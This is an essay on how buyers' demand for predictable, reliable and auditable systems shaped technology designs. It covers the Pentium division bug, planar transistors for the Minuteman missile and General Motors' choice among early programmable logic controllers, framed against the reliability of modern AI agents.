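# How buyer demand for predictability has steered past technology architectures

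## What predictability means to a buyer, and how buyers influence design

Technical feasibility, cost and compatibility usually determine a technology's design, but customers sometimes also demand a product whose behaviour they can predict, check and explain afterwards. Seven historical cases, from the transistors in missiles to secure operating systems, help show when that demand, rather than engineers' ambition, decided which design won. In two of them, the demand failed or suppliers met it in an unexpected way. The focus is on architecture, the basic way a system is organised, because it is hard to change later, while a supplier can add or drop a single feature when a large customer complains.

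Buyers now face the question of predictability with artificial intelligence. A language model is a program that writes text one fragment at a time, choosing each fragment by calculating with billions of numbers. Training on large amounts of text sets those numbers. No programmer writes the resulting behaviour line by line, so neither the builder nor the buyer can work it out by reading the code. A business can put such a model in a workflow, where ordinary program code fixes the sequence of steps and the model handles some of them. Or it can use an agent, in which the model chooses and carries out a series of actions using software tools. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) found that agents' accuracy has risen quickly but their reliability only a little. Customers generally want buyer control, the ability to determine what a system does for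 their own purposes. That differs from human oversight, people's ability to monitor, correct or stop an AI system, including when its user would prefer otherwise.

### Four properties that can come apart

Predictability is how well a buyer can tell in advance what a system will do, including when and how it will fail. *What is Predictability for Real-Time Systems?* (Stankovic and Ramamritham, 1990) tries to define the term for computers that must deliver an answer by a deadline. It calls a system predictable if someone can show that it meets its requirements, given stated assumptions about failures and workload. Those assumptions determine what an engineer can guarantee. One of the paper's examples is a computer that starts to handle any interrupt (a signal that demands immediate attention) within 30 microseconds. This limit covers only the start, and a second interrupt can push the first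 task past its deadline. But an engineer can guarantee that every task finishes within 100 microseconds if at most two interrupts ever overlap, interrupts of the same type come at least 100 microseconds apart, and each task needs 5 microseconds.

A system is deterministic if the same inputs and starting state always give the same result. In real-time systems, that result must also arrive within a known time. *Modeling Time in Computing* (2008) uses the example of a light button, which can have only one effect if pressed when the light is off. *Chaos and Stochastic Models in Physics* (2016) argues that determinism does not imply predictability.

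Intel's 1993 Pentium processor, for example, was deterministic but unreliable for certain numbers. The chip divided by looking up each digit of the answer in a table, and five entries in the table held a 0 instead of a 2. *The Mathematics of the Pentium Division Bug* (Edelman, 1997) explains that once a division reached one of these entries, later steps could not correct the error. Nicely (2011), the mathematician who brought the fault to public notice, gives the correct result of 4,195,835 divided by 3,145,727, which rounds to 1.33382045. According to the programmers' magazine Dr. Dobb's, the faulty chip's answer was 1.333739. The chip gave the same wrong answer every time. Buyers could not have predicted the failure, because only about one in nine billion random pairs of numbers triggered it.

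Whether a system is deterministic also depends on what counts as its input, a point that *Determinism*, an article in *ACM Transactions on Embedded Computing Systems*, makes about models in general. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) gives an example. The company sent a language model the same request for information about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times and got 80 different answers, even though the model was set to always choose the most probable next fragment. The answers varied because a server handles several customers' requests together, and the number in each batch affects the order in which the server adds figures, which in turn affects the rounding. The server is deterministic if everybody's requests count as input, but not from the perspective of a single customer, who sees only their own. When the company rewrote the arithmetic so that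 batch size no longer affected it, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, the deterministic version took 42 seconds to do work that normally took 26.

Reliability is correct behaviour sustained over time and across repeated runs. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004), a standard set of definitions, calls it "continuity of correct service". The Feynman answers show reliability without determinism, at least about his birthplace. They were identical for the first 102 fragments, after which 992 said he was born in "Queens, New York" and 8 said "New York City", both of which are correct.

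Many systems are also predictable without being reliable. Stankovic and Ramamritham mention an assembly line that can handle five items a minute and fails if it gets more. A manager who knows the limit can plan around it. Rabanser and colleagues argue that expected failures are better than unexpected ones, even when the unexpected ones are rarer. They point to aviation and nuclear power, where engineers model the ways a system may fail before anyone relies on it.

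Auditability is the ability of someone other than the builder to establish afterwards what a system did and why. It is separate from reliability, so a shop till that misreads prices but prints every item on a paper roll is auditable but unreliable. Determinism makes auditing easier because an auditor can run the system again. Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, repeatedly sent identical requests to fourteen commercial deployments of language models, asking whether the documents for a medical device met a given requirement. Twelve changed at least one verdict. If a verdict from such a service changes after a software update, an auditor cannot tell without many repeat runs whether the update caused the change. A verdict can still be wrong even if a rerun reproduces it exactly, and Suzuki treats reproducibility and accuracy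 separately.

### The arithmetic of long chains

Buyers of complicated systems have a particular reason to worry about reliability, as small failure rates compound over many steps. If a task has n steps that must all succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability p, the whole task succeeds with probability p^n. When each step works 99 times in 100, a chain of fifty steps fails nearly two times in five, because 0.99^50 is about 0.61. Raising p to 0.999 raises the chain's chance of success to about 0.95. For small failure rates, p^n is close to e^(−n(1−p)), so only the product of the number of steps and the failure rate matters. A tenfold cut in the failure rate therefore allows a chain ten times as long with about the same chance of success, since 0.999^500 is also about 0.61.

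The product law came out of weapons engineering. According to the University of St Andrews' *A brief history of reliability*, the first ten of Germany's V-1 missiles reportedly all failed despite high-quality parts, and the mathematician Robert Lusser derived the law as a consultant on the project. It holds only under special assumptions, and the one that fails most often is independence.

If steps tend to fail together, the chain does better than p^n. A chain of fifty steps, each with a 0.99 probability of success, succeeds with probability 0.50 if no two failures ever occur in the same run, and 0.99 if all the failures occur in the same runs. PTC's *Product Rule*, a help page from an engineering software company, gives the example of two equally strong items that suffer the same shock in transit, where a load that breaks one will probably break the other. In *APIFlow-Bench*, Wan, Nourian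 and colleagues (2026) calculated from one AI model's success rate on single tasks that it should complete about 35% of twenty-task chains. It completed 72.7%, partly because its successes clustered and partly because the grading of a chain skipped some intermediate steps.

Backups are less useful when the same shock can destroy both units. Suppose two units each work with probability 0.9 and either one is enough. The chance that at least one works is 0.99 if they fail independently, but only 0.9 if they always fail together. A buyer who pays for a duplicate therefore has good reason to ask what could break both units at once.

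Retrying failed steps also makes a chain more reliable. If a system notices every failed step and tries it once more with the same chance of success, the success rate of a step rises from 0.99 to 0.9999, and that of a fifty-step chain from 0.61 to 0.995. If the system notices only half of its failures, the chain's success rate is 0.78. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a model in which errors linger before they do damage. Each step has a 3% chance of introducing an error, and an error already present has a 5% chance per step of ruining the task. Over 100 steps, the task has about a 10% chance of surviving if nothing corrects the errors, and about 60% if each step has a one-in-four chance of correcting one. These numbers are illustrative, but repair does depend on noticing errors.

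Some actions cannot be undone and tried again. Wang and colleagues give the example of a sent message. Avižienis and colleagues distinguish repair, which needs an outside agent such as a technician, from fault tolerance, which keeps a system working through a fault without one. A factory can call an electrician at night, but a missile crew can do little after launch, so two buyers facing the same odds of failure may want quite different architectures.

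### Four channels of influence

The most direct way for a buyer to shape a design is a written specification, which sets out before the purchase what the product must do. It usually also states what assurance the supplier must provide, meaning evidence, such as tests, proofs or documents, that the system has the properties claimed for it. How far a specification fixes the architecture depends on its wording. Stankovic and Ramamritham describe one system with 100 recurring tasks, whose designers run them in a fixed order and leave out caches and virtual memory, which are common in computers but make timing hard to calculate. In another system, with 25 tasks, a scheduler chooses the order while the system runs, and the designers can still guarantee every deadline as long as the tasks always need less than 69% of the processor's time. A buyer who specifies that "tasks shall run in a fixed order"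 rules out the second design, perhaps unintentionally, whereas the requirement that "every task shall meet its deadline" allows both.

Standards committees spread a buyer's demand to suppliers the buyer has never dealt with. They also make it harder to tell who made the demand, because suppliers sit on them too. For many years, different computers stored fractional numbers in incompatible formats. *Intel's $475 million error* (2024), a study of the Pentium fault, recounts that the standard that ended this in 1985 followed the characteristics of a chip Intel had already developed. A standard that requires predictable behaviour is therefore, on its own, weak evidence that buyers asked for it.

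Certification is an authority's formal approval of the assurance as sufficient for use. Buyers may support a certification rule because it spares each of them the work of checking, or they may be subject to one already in place, as medical-device makers are. Suzuki notes that under an international standard incorporated into US regulations, software in a quality management system needs validation for its intended use, including when it changes. A device maker that buys such software has a strong reason to pass the requirement on to the vendor.

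Buyers can also influence design by refusing to buy. When the Pentium fault became public in late 1994, Intel at first offered a new chip only to customers who could convince one of its engineers that they needed the accuracy. On 12 December IBM stopped shipping computers with the Pentium. A week later Intel agreed to replace the chip for everyone, at a cost of $475 million. *Intel's $475 million error* also describes weeks of press criticism and mockery before Intel agreed, so IBM was not solely responsible for the change. Refusal is limited as a way to steer design because it comes after the supplier has built the product. The supplier also learns only what the customer will not accept, which is less useful than knowing what to build.

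A customer's own demand for predictability differs from a regulator's, even when both ask for the same thing. The customer can choose whether to accept a higher price or lower speed in exchange for predictability. A regulator's rule binds everyone in the field, including buyers who would have taken the cheaper product, so a purchase made under it reveals little about what the buyer wanted. In practice, a buyer's request can combine the two. A device maker that asks for validated software is passing on a rule, but if it also insists on byte-identical output, it is adding a demand of its own, because, as Suzuki says, regulation does not require that. Evidence that buyers asked for predictability before the rule existed, or that buyers the rule never covered also asked for it, can help separate the two. Governments are hard to classify because they are customers when they spend their own budgets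 and regulators when they set terms for other people's purchases.

### A test for the historical cases

Showing that buyers' demand for predictability made the difference takes more than finding a predictable design that won and a customer who was pleased with it. Four questions apply to every case. First, was there a real rival design that somebody had built or could have built at the time? Second, what did buyers say they wanted, preferably in documents that predate the outcome, since people can easily supply good reasons for a choice once it has succeeded? Third, what shows that the demand for predictability decided the outcome? Good evidence would be a buyer who paid more, waited longer or accepted a slower product to get it. Fourth, what else could explain the result? The usual candidates are cost, compatibility with equipment that buyers already owned, scale of production and regulation,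 which often favour the same design that a cautious buyer would have picked anyway.

The Pentium affair fails at the first question. Customers who wanted a chip they could trust forced Intel to change its replacement policy, but they were not choosing between two ways of building a processor. Intel had already begun to correct the table's entries before the public heard of the fault, and the corrected chip still looked up its digits in a table.

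## Missile electronics: reliability requirements and the planar silicon transistor

Unlike the Pentium's buyers, the engineers who built the Minuteman missile could choose between two designs for the same part. Minuteman is an American nuclear missile that entered service in 1962. Its guidance computer needed transistors, the small switches and amplifiers that were replacing vacuum tubes. A mesa transistor left its most sensitive surfaces exposed, while a planar transistor covered them with a thin layer of silicon dioxide, the main ingredient of glass. The planar design won, and chips still depend on it. According to the Computer History Museum's caption *Planar Transistor-Type 2N1613 (Sealed Package), Fairchild, 1960*, the physicist Jean Hoerni developed the planar process to solve problems with Minuteman's transistors, but the dates support only part of that account.

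### A missile that was always switched on

Minuteman used solid fuel, so it could stand in an underground silo, ready to launch at the first sign of an attack. Some parts of the guidance system, such as the gyroscopes that sense changes in direction, needed hours to warm up. Much of the electronics therefore had to run continuously, possibly for years, according to *Firms Seek Ultrareliability For Minuteman Missile Program* (2000), Electronic Design's summary of its own September 1960 report.

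The number of parts made high reliability difficult to achieve. The first Minuteman computer had 1,521 transistors, 6,282 diodes and 5,094 resistors, according to *Inside the guidance system and computer of the Minuteman III nuclear missile*. Suppose that each of these 12,897 parts has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in a year, that failures are independent and that any one of them disables the computer. By the product law, the computer has a 28% chance of lasting the year. If each part is 100 times less likely to fail, the chance rises to about 99%. These failure rates are invented, but Autonetics, the division of North American Aviation that built the guidance system, did want a hundredfold improvement from its suppliers.

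Autonetics began its parts programme in late 1959. It planned to station specialists in every component maker's factory to observe the work. It also gave each component a serial number and kept a record of its manufacturing history to help engineers trace faults to their origin.

Bolton (2009), in *Parts Control*, describes similar demands from the supplier's side. He was an engineer at Univac, which began work in 1969 on computers for Minuteman III, a later version of the missile. The main contractor asked Univac to list every way a critical component could fail and explain how it would screen out components that might fail in those ways. Ordinary military-grade parts were not good enough. Every part went through electrical and environmental tests and a burn-in, a period of running under power that exposes weak parts early. Engineers measured each part before and after, and cared less about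 how much it had changed than about whether it had changed like the rest of the batch. If good parts drifted by 10%, for example, a part that stayed the same was suspect.

Univac's engineers handled the computer's master clock similarly. Its frequency drifted predictably with age, so they set it at one end of the permitted range and let it drift towards the other.

Component makers also had to report every change in their materials or methods, and Univac audited them at least once a year to make sure they did. These controls raised the cost of a two-cent diode to almost $2. The computers, which ran around the clock at launch control sites, averaged more than 25,000 hours between failures, or nearly three years.

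### How a speck of dust could stop a mesa transistor

A transistor has three regions of silicon: the emitter, the base and the collector. Each contains traces of an impurity that determines how it conducts electricity. The regions meet at boundaries called junctions, and the device works by controlling the current that crosses them. To make a mesa transistor, workers diffused impurities into the top of a silicon wafer to form the regions one above another. They then etched away the surrounding silicon, leaving a small flat-topped hill. The edge of the junction between base and collector was exposed on the side of the hill, and the edge of the junction between emitter and base was exposed on top.

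Fairchild Semiconductor, founded in California in 1957 by eight scientists and engineers, sealed its mesa transistors in metal cans filled with dry nitrogen. Some became unstable anyway, and the voltage they could withstand fell by tens of volts. In *The Role of Fairchild in Silicon Technology in the Early Days*, Moore (1998) recalls that a technician cut open a faulty transistor, looked at it under a microscope with the power on, and saw a spot of light where a tiny particle had settled on the side of the mesa. When the technician removed the particle, the transistor recovered. The strong electric field at the edge of the junction had evidently attracted the particle.

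Moore, one of Fairchild's founders, adds that tapping almost any packaged mesa transistor hard enough with a pencil could produce the fault. Fairchild made this into a test and threw away the transistors that failed. Careful cleaning also helped, but the company never got rid of the particles completely, perhaps because welding the can shut created new ones. The test was of limited use for a missile that had to wait for years, because it could catch only the particles that came loose during the tapping. A transistor that passed might still fail later without warning.

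### Hoerni's process, step by step

Hoerni's transistor was flat. The wafer served as the collector, and a layer of silicon dioxide covered its surface. Workers coated the oxide with a light-sensitive material, shone light through a patterned mask and etched a hole in the oxide. An impurity then entered the silicon through the hole in a furnace and formed the base. New oxide grew over the opening. The workers used a second mask to cut a smaller hole in the new oxide and diffused a different impurity through it to form the emitter inside the base. They used a third mask to open small windows for the contacts, then deposited aluminium over the surface and used a fourth mask to etch it into separate contacts.

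The oxide protects the junctions because impurities spread sideways under its edge almost as far as they move down into the silicon. Each junction therefore meets the surface under existing oxide, a few thousandths of a millimetre from the hole. Other manufacturers exposed the junctions by stripping off the oxide after diffusion, because they thought it was full of contaminants. Hoerni left it in place, so a loose particle landed on an insulator and could do no harm unless it was big enough to bridge two of the metal contacts.

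The oxide also improved performance by reducing leakage currents, sometimes to as little as 1% of those in a mesa transistor, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The Silicon Dioxide Solution*. But the process was harder, and at first only a few transistors in every hundred worked, mainly because of tiny holes in the oxide. The process also did not end all reliability problems. The Computer History Museum's online timeline page *1959* mentions several that troubled the industry in the 1960s, including "purple plague" on the gold wires that connected the chips.

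### What Minuteman caused

Hoerni wrote down the idea on 1 December 1957, before Fairchild had any orders. His notebook described the oxide as protection against contamination during handling and packaging. He was trying to make transistors more reliable, but no customer had asked him to. Fairchild did not pursue the idea at first, partly because its equipment could make only three masks and partly because it was still struggling to produce a mesa transistor.

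IBM placed Fairchild's first order in early 1958, for 100 transistors at $150 each for a bomber's computer. Fairchild introduced the mesa transistor that August as the 2N697, and Autonetics selected it for Minuteman. The particle problem appeared late in the year and threatened the young company's survival, according to the Computer History Museum's *1958*. In January 1959, Hoerni sent his old notes to the company's patent attorney. A colleague improvised a fourth mask in February, and Hoerni demonstrated a working planar transistor in March. Fairchild sold its first planar transistor in April 1960 and decided a few months later to make all its transistors planar.

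The particle problem probably added urgency, given the order of events, but Hoerni had other reasons to return to his notebook. IEEE Spectrum recounts that he was annoyed when Moore's team beat his to the company's first transistor, and that he set out to make a better one. Bell Labs had also reported in the spring of 1958 that oxide protected the silicon beneath it. Failures in Fairchild's only product would have alarmed its managers whoever the customer was. The Autonetics parts programme began months after the demonstration, so it cannot have prompted the invention.

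The evidence that the buyer influenced which design won is better. Texas Instruments, Motorola and others were selling mesa transistors at competitive prices, so Autonetics could have bought those instead when it insisted on Fairchild's planar transistors for Minuteman's guidance and control systems. According to IEEE Spectrum, aerospace customers began to demand planar parts only after Fairchild had committed to them. But Moore remembers the planar design as a way to make the very reliable transistors that Minuteman's specifications called for, which suggests Fairchild had the missile in mind when it took the risk.

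Military customers could also afford strict requirements. In the mid and late 1950s they paid about twice as much per device as private customers, according to *Anteing Up* (Slomovic, 1988), a RAND paper on the government's role in microelectronics. In 1960 the federal government bought 48% of American semiconductor shipments by value. The demand for reliability was probably not the only reason planar transistors spread, since their lower leakage and steadier amplification would have attracted some customers anyway. By the end of 1961, Fairchild was the largest American producer of high-performance silicon transistors, according to the Computer History Museum's *Fairchild Semiconductor*.

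An earlier military requirement may also have mattered. Germanium, the usual transistor material in the early 1950s, was easier to purify than silicon and worked at higher frequencies at room temperature. But the armed forces wanted parts that worked over a wider range of temperatures, and Slomovic calls this a major source of demand for silicon. Silicon also turned out to be better for forming oxide layers, so military buyers, for a reason unrelated to Hoerni's idea, had supported the material he needed.

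### Minuteman II and the integrated circuit

An integrated circuit combines several transistors and other components on one piece of silicon. Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments built one in 1958, but he had to connect its components with loose wires. In January 1959, Robert Noyce, a founder of Fairchild, realised that Hoerni's oxide could insulate the silicon from metal strips laid on top of it. A manufacturer could then print the connections along with the components. In his notes, Noyce mentioned savings in size, weight and cost.

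The first integrated circuits were expensive and no faster than conventional ones, and Moore says most of the customers were military contractors. In 1962 NASA chose integrated circuits for the Apollo guidance computer, and the Air Force soon chose them for Minuteman II. That autumn, Texas Instruments won a contract to develop 13 custom circuits for the missile. By 1965, Minuteman had overtaken Apollo as the largest user of integrated circuits, according to a Computer History Museum catalogue entry.

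The federal government bought essentially all of the $4 million of integrated circuits that American companies shipped in 1962. Its share was 94% in 1963, 85% in 1964 and 72% in 1965. By 1968 it had fallen to 37%, although government purchases had grown to $115 million a year. Slomovic's figures cover every federal agency, including NASA, so Minuteman's own share was smaller.

These orders came when IBM, the largest private customer of every major semiconductor company in 1960, was unwilling to take the risk and decided against integrated circuits for its new 360 series of computers. Slomovic argues that the high prices the government initially paid justified the suppliers' investment, and that its large orders helped them learn to make the circuits more cheaply. The government also made progress payments, which gave suppliers cash while they worked.

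It is less clear that the Air Force chose integrated circuits because they were predictable. *The Story of Microelectronics* (Parks, 1966) describes a computer circuit in which one integrated circuit replaces 36 separate parts and reduces the connections from 234 to 28, which leaves far fewer places for a fault. But Autonetics published the book after choosing integrated circuits, and the book promotes them. Weight was at least as good a reason, since a lighter computer increased the missile's range. A buyer who cared only about proven behaviour would have stayed with separate transistors, because integrated circuits had almost no service record in 1962 and some advisers warned NASA that they might be unreliable.

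The government did not invent the integrated circuit either. The Army, Navy and Air Force each funded their own approach to making electronics smaller, and Slomovic points out that the integrated circuit matched none of these approaches. Kilby worked without government money, though he knew the military was interested. Slomovic considers whether the industry would have emerged without the government, perhaps a few years later, but thinks military and commercial influences are too entangled to settle the question.

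### Customers who wanted something else

The circuits that Texas Instruments designed for Minuteman sold poorly elsewhere. A flip-flop, which stores a single binary digit, cost $55, and customers preferred the company's general-purpose chips. The planar process did much better, because Fairchild licensed it to other manufacturers and it suited almost any product.

Some of the new customers mainly wanted speed. Seymour Cray of Control Data wanted to build the world's most powerful computer, and the Computer History Museum's *The Legacy of Fairchild* recounts that he gave Fairchild $500,000 to develop a faster silicon transistor. His tightly packed circuits would be too hot for germanium to work reliably, and the silicon transistors already on sale were too slow. Hoerni met the specification in 1961, and Control Data ordered more than 10 million devices in 1964.

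The rest of the Minuteman parts programme remained a niche practice. In his 2013 history of high-reliability electronics for IEEE Press, L. Parker Temple notes that "Minuteman reliability" was still used to describe individual parts well into the 1970s. He also argues that a purchasing system designed for the highest reliability cannot be the cheapest. Commercial customers could do without the serial numbers and factory audits, which added cost to every part. They still got the oxide layer because it also insulated the wiring in an integrated circuit, so manufacturers could not leave it out to save money.

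## Factory control: General Motors and the programmable logic controller

Car factories, unlike Minuteman crews, had electricians on hand, so their managers could tolerate a fault that their own staff could find quickly. In 1968 Hydra-Matic, the transmission division of General Motors (GM), asked suppliers for a small electronic controller, now called a programmable logic controller (PLC), to replace the relays that ran its machines. Three suppliers delivered working controllers with different architectures, and the division tried all three on its production machinery in Ypsilanti, Michigan.

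### Relay panels and minicomputers

A relay is a switch that an electromagnet opens or closes. Electricians built simple logic by wiring relay contacts together. Two contacts in series pass current only when both are closed, so a drill can advance only if a part is in place and the guard is shut. Two contacts in parallel pass current when either is closed.

Hydra-Matic made about two million transmissions a year in the late 1960s. *The Dawn of the Programmable Logic Controller (PLC)* (Ball, 2015) describes a 420-foot line there that turned raw castings into transmission cases, with 58 workstations and 329 cutting tools. Cabinets of relays, timers and motor starters stood along such lines, usually one for each machine. The relays gave off heat, their contacts bounced, and short circuits caused further trouble. The relay controls failed 26 times a month for every 100 machine inputs, which are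 the switches and sensors that monitor a machine. On one line, a stoppage cost an estimated $1,600 a minute.

Relay panels were also slow to alter. Staff had to redo the documentation and then change the wiring, which took hours, according to a former Hydra-Matic engineer's article in NSCC's *Introduction to PLCs*, a Canadian college textbook. Car plants closed for two to three months every year to make the changes that new models required.

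With a minicomputer, a factory could change a machine's behaviour without rewiring it, but minicomputers were expensive. In the mid-1960s an industrial computer project cost about half a million dollars, half of it for hardware and half for programming, according to Control Engineering's *How Programmable Logic Controllers Emerged from Industry Needs*. Competition later brought most installations down to about $200,000. Bedford Associates, a Massachusetts engineering firm that put minicomputers into machine tools, still needed about six months to program and debug each one.

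Walker (2012), in *The Programmable Logic Controller*, a thesis based largely on patents, found other complaints. Engineers at Modicon, a company that Bedford set up to make controllers, wrote in 1969 that industrial computers often broke down and that factories depended on outside specialists to program them. A year later they described a timing problem. Computers often handled an outside signal by interrupting the running program. If the program then restarted from an arbitrary point, the computer might run some parts too rarely, and a machine could wait a long time for a response. Modicon was selling an alternative, so its engineers had a reason to emphasize these faults.

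The three minicomputers that Hydra-Matic installed between 1965 and 1969 worked well, and the division's managers documented fewer rejects and less scrap. But an entire test line depended on one IBM machine, and an engineer unhappy with the company's support eventually telephoned IBM's chief executive. Few plant managers could have relied on reaching someone so senior. Suppliers of the new controllers learned not to use the word "computer" with customers, and Bedford formed the name Modicon from "modular digital controller".

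### What General Motors asked for

In April 1968, long before GM drew up its own standard for factory networks, Hydra-Matic engineer Dave Emmett proposed a "standard machine controller". His colleague Bill Stone presented the idea at a machine-tool conference in May, and the request for proposals, with only four pages of design specifications, followed in June.

The controller had to be modular and to work near high voltages and vibrating machinery. It needed 32 inputs and 16 outputs, expandable to 256 and 128. The inputs had to accept 120-volt signals from factory switches, and the outputs had to deliver up to 4 amps. Eight timers had to run at once, each adjustable from a tenth of a second to ten seconds. The memory would start at 1K, or roughly a thousand words, and expand to 4K. Stored programs had to survive a power failure of up to 12 hours. The controller also had to show the state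 of its input and output signals and be easy to program and reprogram.

GlobalSpec's *How the PLC Revolutionized Industrial Process Control* adds that GM required deterministic behavior and programming in ladder diagrams, the drawings that electricians already used for relay circuits. The ladder-diagram requirement is doubtful, because Ball's list of the main requirements does not include it and two of the three controllers that GM accepted for trial did not use ladder diagrams. The requirement "easy to reprogram" left the method open, which is probably why such different designs could compete.

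Seven companies obtained the specification, and three delivered a controller. Hydra-Matic's staff reportedly leaned towards Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), a respected maker of minicomputers.

### Three ways to hold a program

The PDP-14, a controller made by Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), kept its program in wires woven through small magnetic cores. The path of the wires fixed the instructions, so a surge or power cut could not change them. DEC's *The PDP-14 Programmable Controller* (1972) advertises this as protection against electrical interference. Walker found two further reasons for the design in DEC's patents: losing the control program could be dangerous as well as expensive for a plant, and memory that a user could rewrite cost more.

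A customer could test a program on an ordinary computer before DEC wove the memory. But to change the program afterwards, the plant had to send DEC a new program on punched tape and wait about a week for a new memory board. DEC's 1969 manual explained how to reprogram the controller in the field, according to a mailing-list exchange with Hilpert (2015), but DEC normally did the initial programming at its factory.

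The PDQ-II came from Information Instruments, or 3-I, a long-standing Hydra-Matic contractor that had already helped put a clutch assembly machine under computer control. Its programs consisted of Boolean expressions, which combine true-or-false conditions with AND, OR and NOT. The programs could be complex, and the controller ran them so fast that its supporters joked PDQ stood for "pretty damn quick". To change a program, staff used a teletypewriter and a minicomputer to punch a paper tape, then fed it into a special loader.

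Work on the Modicon 084 began before GM had asked for anything. Dick Morley, a founder of Bedford Associates, wrote a 12-page memo about such a controller on 1 January 1968, and the firm had a prototype running by March. Machine-tool builders saw it that spring, and their comments led Bedford to choose ladder diagrams for programming. Buyers other than GM therefore shaped the feature that later became the industry's standard. To program the 084, staff plugged in a separate unit and keyed in the diagram. In May, Bedford's sales manager heard Stone's talk and realised that his firm already had something close to what GM wanted.

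The 084 was also the only one of the three in a hardened case. In Manufacturing Automation's *Christening the controller*, Morley recalls that an engineer at the toolmaker Landis wrapped live welding cables around an 084 and poured Coke over it in front of DEC's president, and that it kept running. Morley adds that DEC soon cancelled the PDP-14, but DEC was still advertising it in 1972, so his account may be embellished.

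| | PDP-14 | PDQ-II | Modicon 084 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivered to Hydra-Matic | June 1969 | Summer 1969 | November 1969 |
| First task | Gear grinder | Part of an assembly machine | Gear grinder |
| Notation | Boolean | Boolean | Ladder diagram |
| To change the program | New memory board from DEC, in about a week | New paper tape and a special loader | Plug-in programming unit |
| Time in service there | Until 1971 | Until 1971 | More than ten years |

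### One rung, read by an electrician

A ladder diagram has two vertical lines for the power supply and a horizontal rung for each output. The rung below extends an example in Walker's thesis by adding a safety guard. The motor runs when a closed path connects the left side to the right.

```
|       START         STOP      GUARD      MOTOR   |
|---+----] [----+-----]/[--------] [--------( )----|
|   |           |                                  |
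|   +----] [----+                                  |
|       MOTOR                                      |
```

The START contact is closed while an operator holds the button down. STOP, drawn with a slash, stays closed until someone presses it, and GUARD is closed while the guard is shut. Pressing START completes the path and starts the motor. That closes the MOTOR contact underneath, which keeps the path complete after the operator lets go. The Boolean version, MOTOR = (START OR MOTOR) AND (NOT STOP) AND GUARD, contains the same logic, but an electrician used to wiring diagrams can follow the drawing without learning anything new.

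Suppose the motor stops and will not start again. The electrician finds the rung that ends in MOTOR and checks the indicator lamp for each input on it. The START lamp lights when someone presses the button, and the STOP lamp is dark, as it should be. The GUARD lamp is dark too, so that contact is open. Either the guard is not properly shut or its switch or wiring has failed. The electrician can narrow down the fault this way without understanding the other rungs.

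This method also worked on DEC's controller. The *PDP 14 Product Summary 1972* gives the example of a solenoid, an electrically operated plunger, that should move when two limit switches are on. If it does not move and one switch's lamp is off, that switch needs replacing. If both switch lamps are on but the solenoid's lamp is off, the fault is in the controller.

### The scan cycle and the longest delay

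All the relays in a panel respond to their inputs at the same time, whereas a processor carries out instructions one at a time. A PLC typically imitates the panel by repeating a short cycle, called a scan. It copies the state of every input into memory, runs the whole program from the top rung to the bottom using those copies, and then sets all the outputs. Since the copies do not change during a scan, two rungs that use the same switch always get the same value for it. The PDP-14 instead tested the inputs again at each rung.

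According to Walker, a scan typically takes 10 to 50 milliseconds, while a relay takes around 10 to 20 milliseconds to switch. An engineer can calculate the longest delay from the scan time. Suppose the input circuit takes 5 milliseconds to register a change, each scan takes 20 and the output device takes 10. If the circuit registers a change just after the controller has copied the inputs, the change waits one full scan to be copied and another for the program to finish and set the outputs. The longest delay is 5 + 20 + 20 + 10 = 55 milliseconds. If the circuit registers the change just before the copy, the delay is 35 milliseconds.

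A part moving at half a metre per second travels between 17.5 and 27.5 millimetres in that time, so the engineer knows how far ahead to place the switch. But a signal that lasts less than one scan can start and end between two copies and have no effect.

The calculation also depends on a constant scan time. Walker points out that conditional jumps can make the scan time vary, and that longer programs take longer to run. The PDP-14 needed about 15 milliseconds for each 1K of memory, or about 60 milliseconds for a full 4K program. That was slow by computer-room standards, but a buyer could calculate the scan time before installing the machine.

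### Why Hydra-Matic kept the 084

Hydra-Matic's engineers disagreed about which controller was better. The Computer Group preferred the PDQ-II for its speed and more powerful logic. Emmett's Circuitry Group, which was responsible for relay controls, preferred the 084 and saw the complex programming that the Computer Group admired as a drawback. Emmett expected ladder diagrams to keep training and support costs low, and he argued that a new technology had to "emulate what was already in place" to be widely accepted. Douglas Brant, who worked on specifications for the plant's equipment, thought the rivalry was mainly about territory.

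The best evidence of GM's reasons is its engineers' written comparison of the three controllers against its requirements, quoted in *Борьба за разработку ПЛК* (2014), an article in the Russian trade magazine Control Engineering Россия. The engineers wrote that the PDP-14 failed the memory requirement because its memory was read-only. DEC was also the only supplier that refused to provide a program listing for the wiring table. The engineers preferred the other two suppliers on this point because a listing sped up installation and fault-finding and reduced errors. Ball, however, reports that Hydra-Matic's management thought all three controllers met the specification. The wording on reprogramming may have been loose enough to allow both judgements.

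Hydra-Matic replaced its PDP-14 in 1971, but unreliability was not why DEC lost. In May 1970 Stone reported that the new controllers would cut failures from 26 a month to a projected 8 for every 100 machine inputs, and electrical maintenance from 26 hours a month to 13. He based almost all of this on the PDP-14, which had been running for nearly a year. DEC had also delivered five months before Modicon and had a strong relationship with GM.

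The design that was hardest to alter therefore lost, even though its fixed memory gave the best protection against accidental changes. GM's staff wanted to read and change the machine's behaviour themselves, so they were asking for control as well as predictability. The two are closely connected in a factory, because an electrician who can read and change the program can tell what the machine will do next and can correct a known fault without waiting a week.

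Cost is a good explanation for why PLCs beat minicomputers, since early models sold for $3,500 to $7,000. It explains less about the contest between the three controllers, because downtime cost $1,600 a minute and the price difference between the cheapest and most expensive early PLCs equaled only about two minutes of it. The 084's hardened case must have helped, and it would have appealed to any factory, regardless of how the controller was programmed.

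Compatibility is the most serious rival explanation. The 084 suited the drawings and skills that Hydra-Matic already had, and Emmett said openly that this was why he wanted it. But compatibility is hard to separate from predictability, because familiar drawings made the controller's behaviour easy to foresee. The German company Siemens at first programmed its controllers only in a text notation called statement list, and did very well with it. A Siemens history that NSCC quotes attributes the difference to the generally less intensive training of skilled workers in the United States. Buyers therefore needed a notation that their own staff could read, but it did not have to be ladder diagrams.

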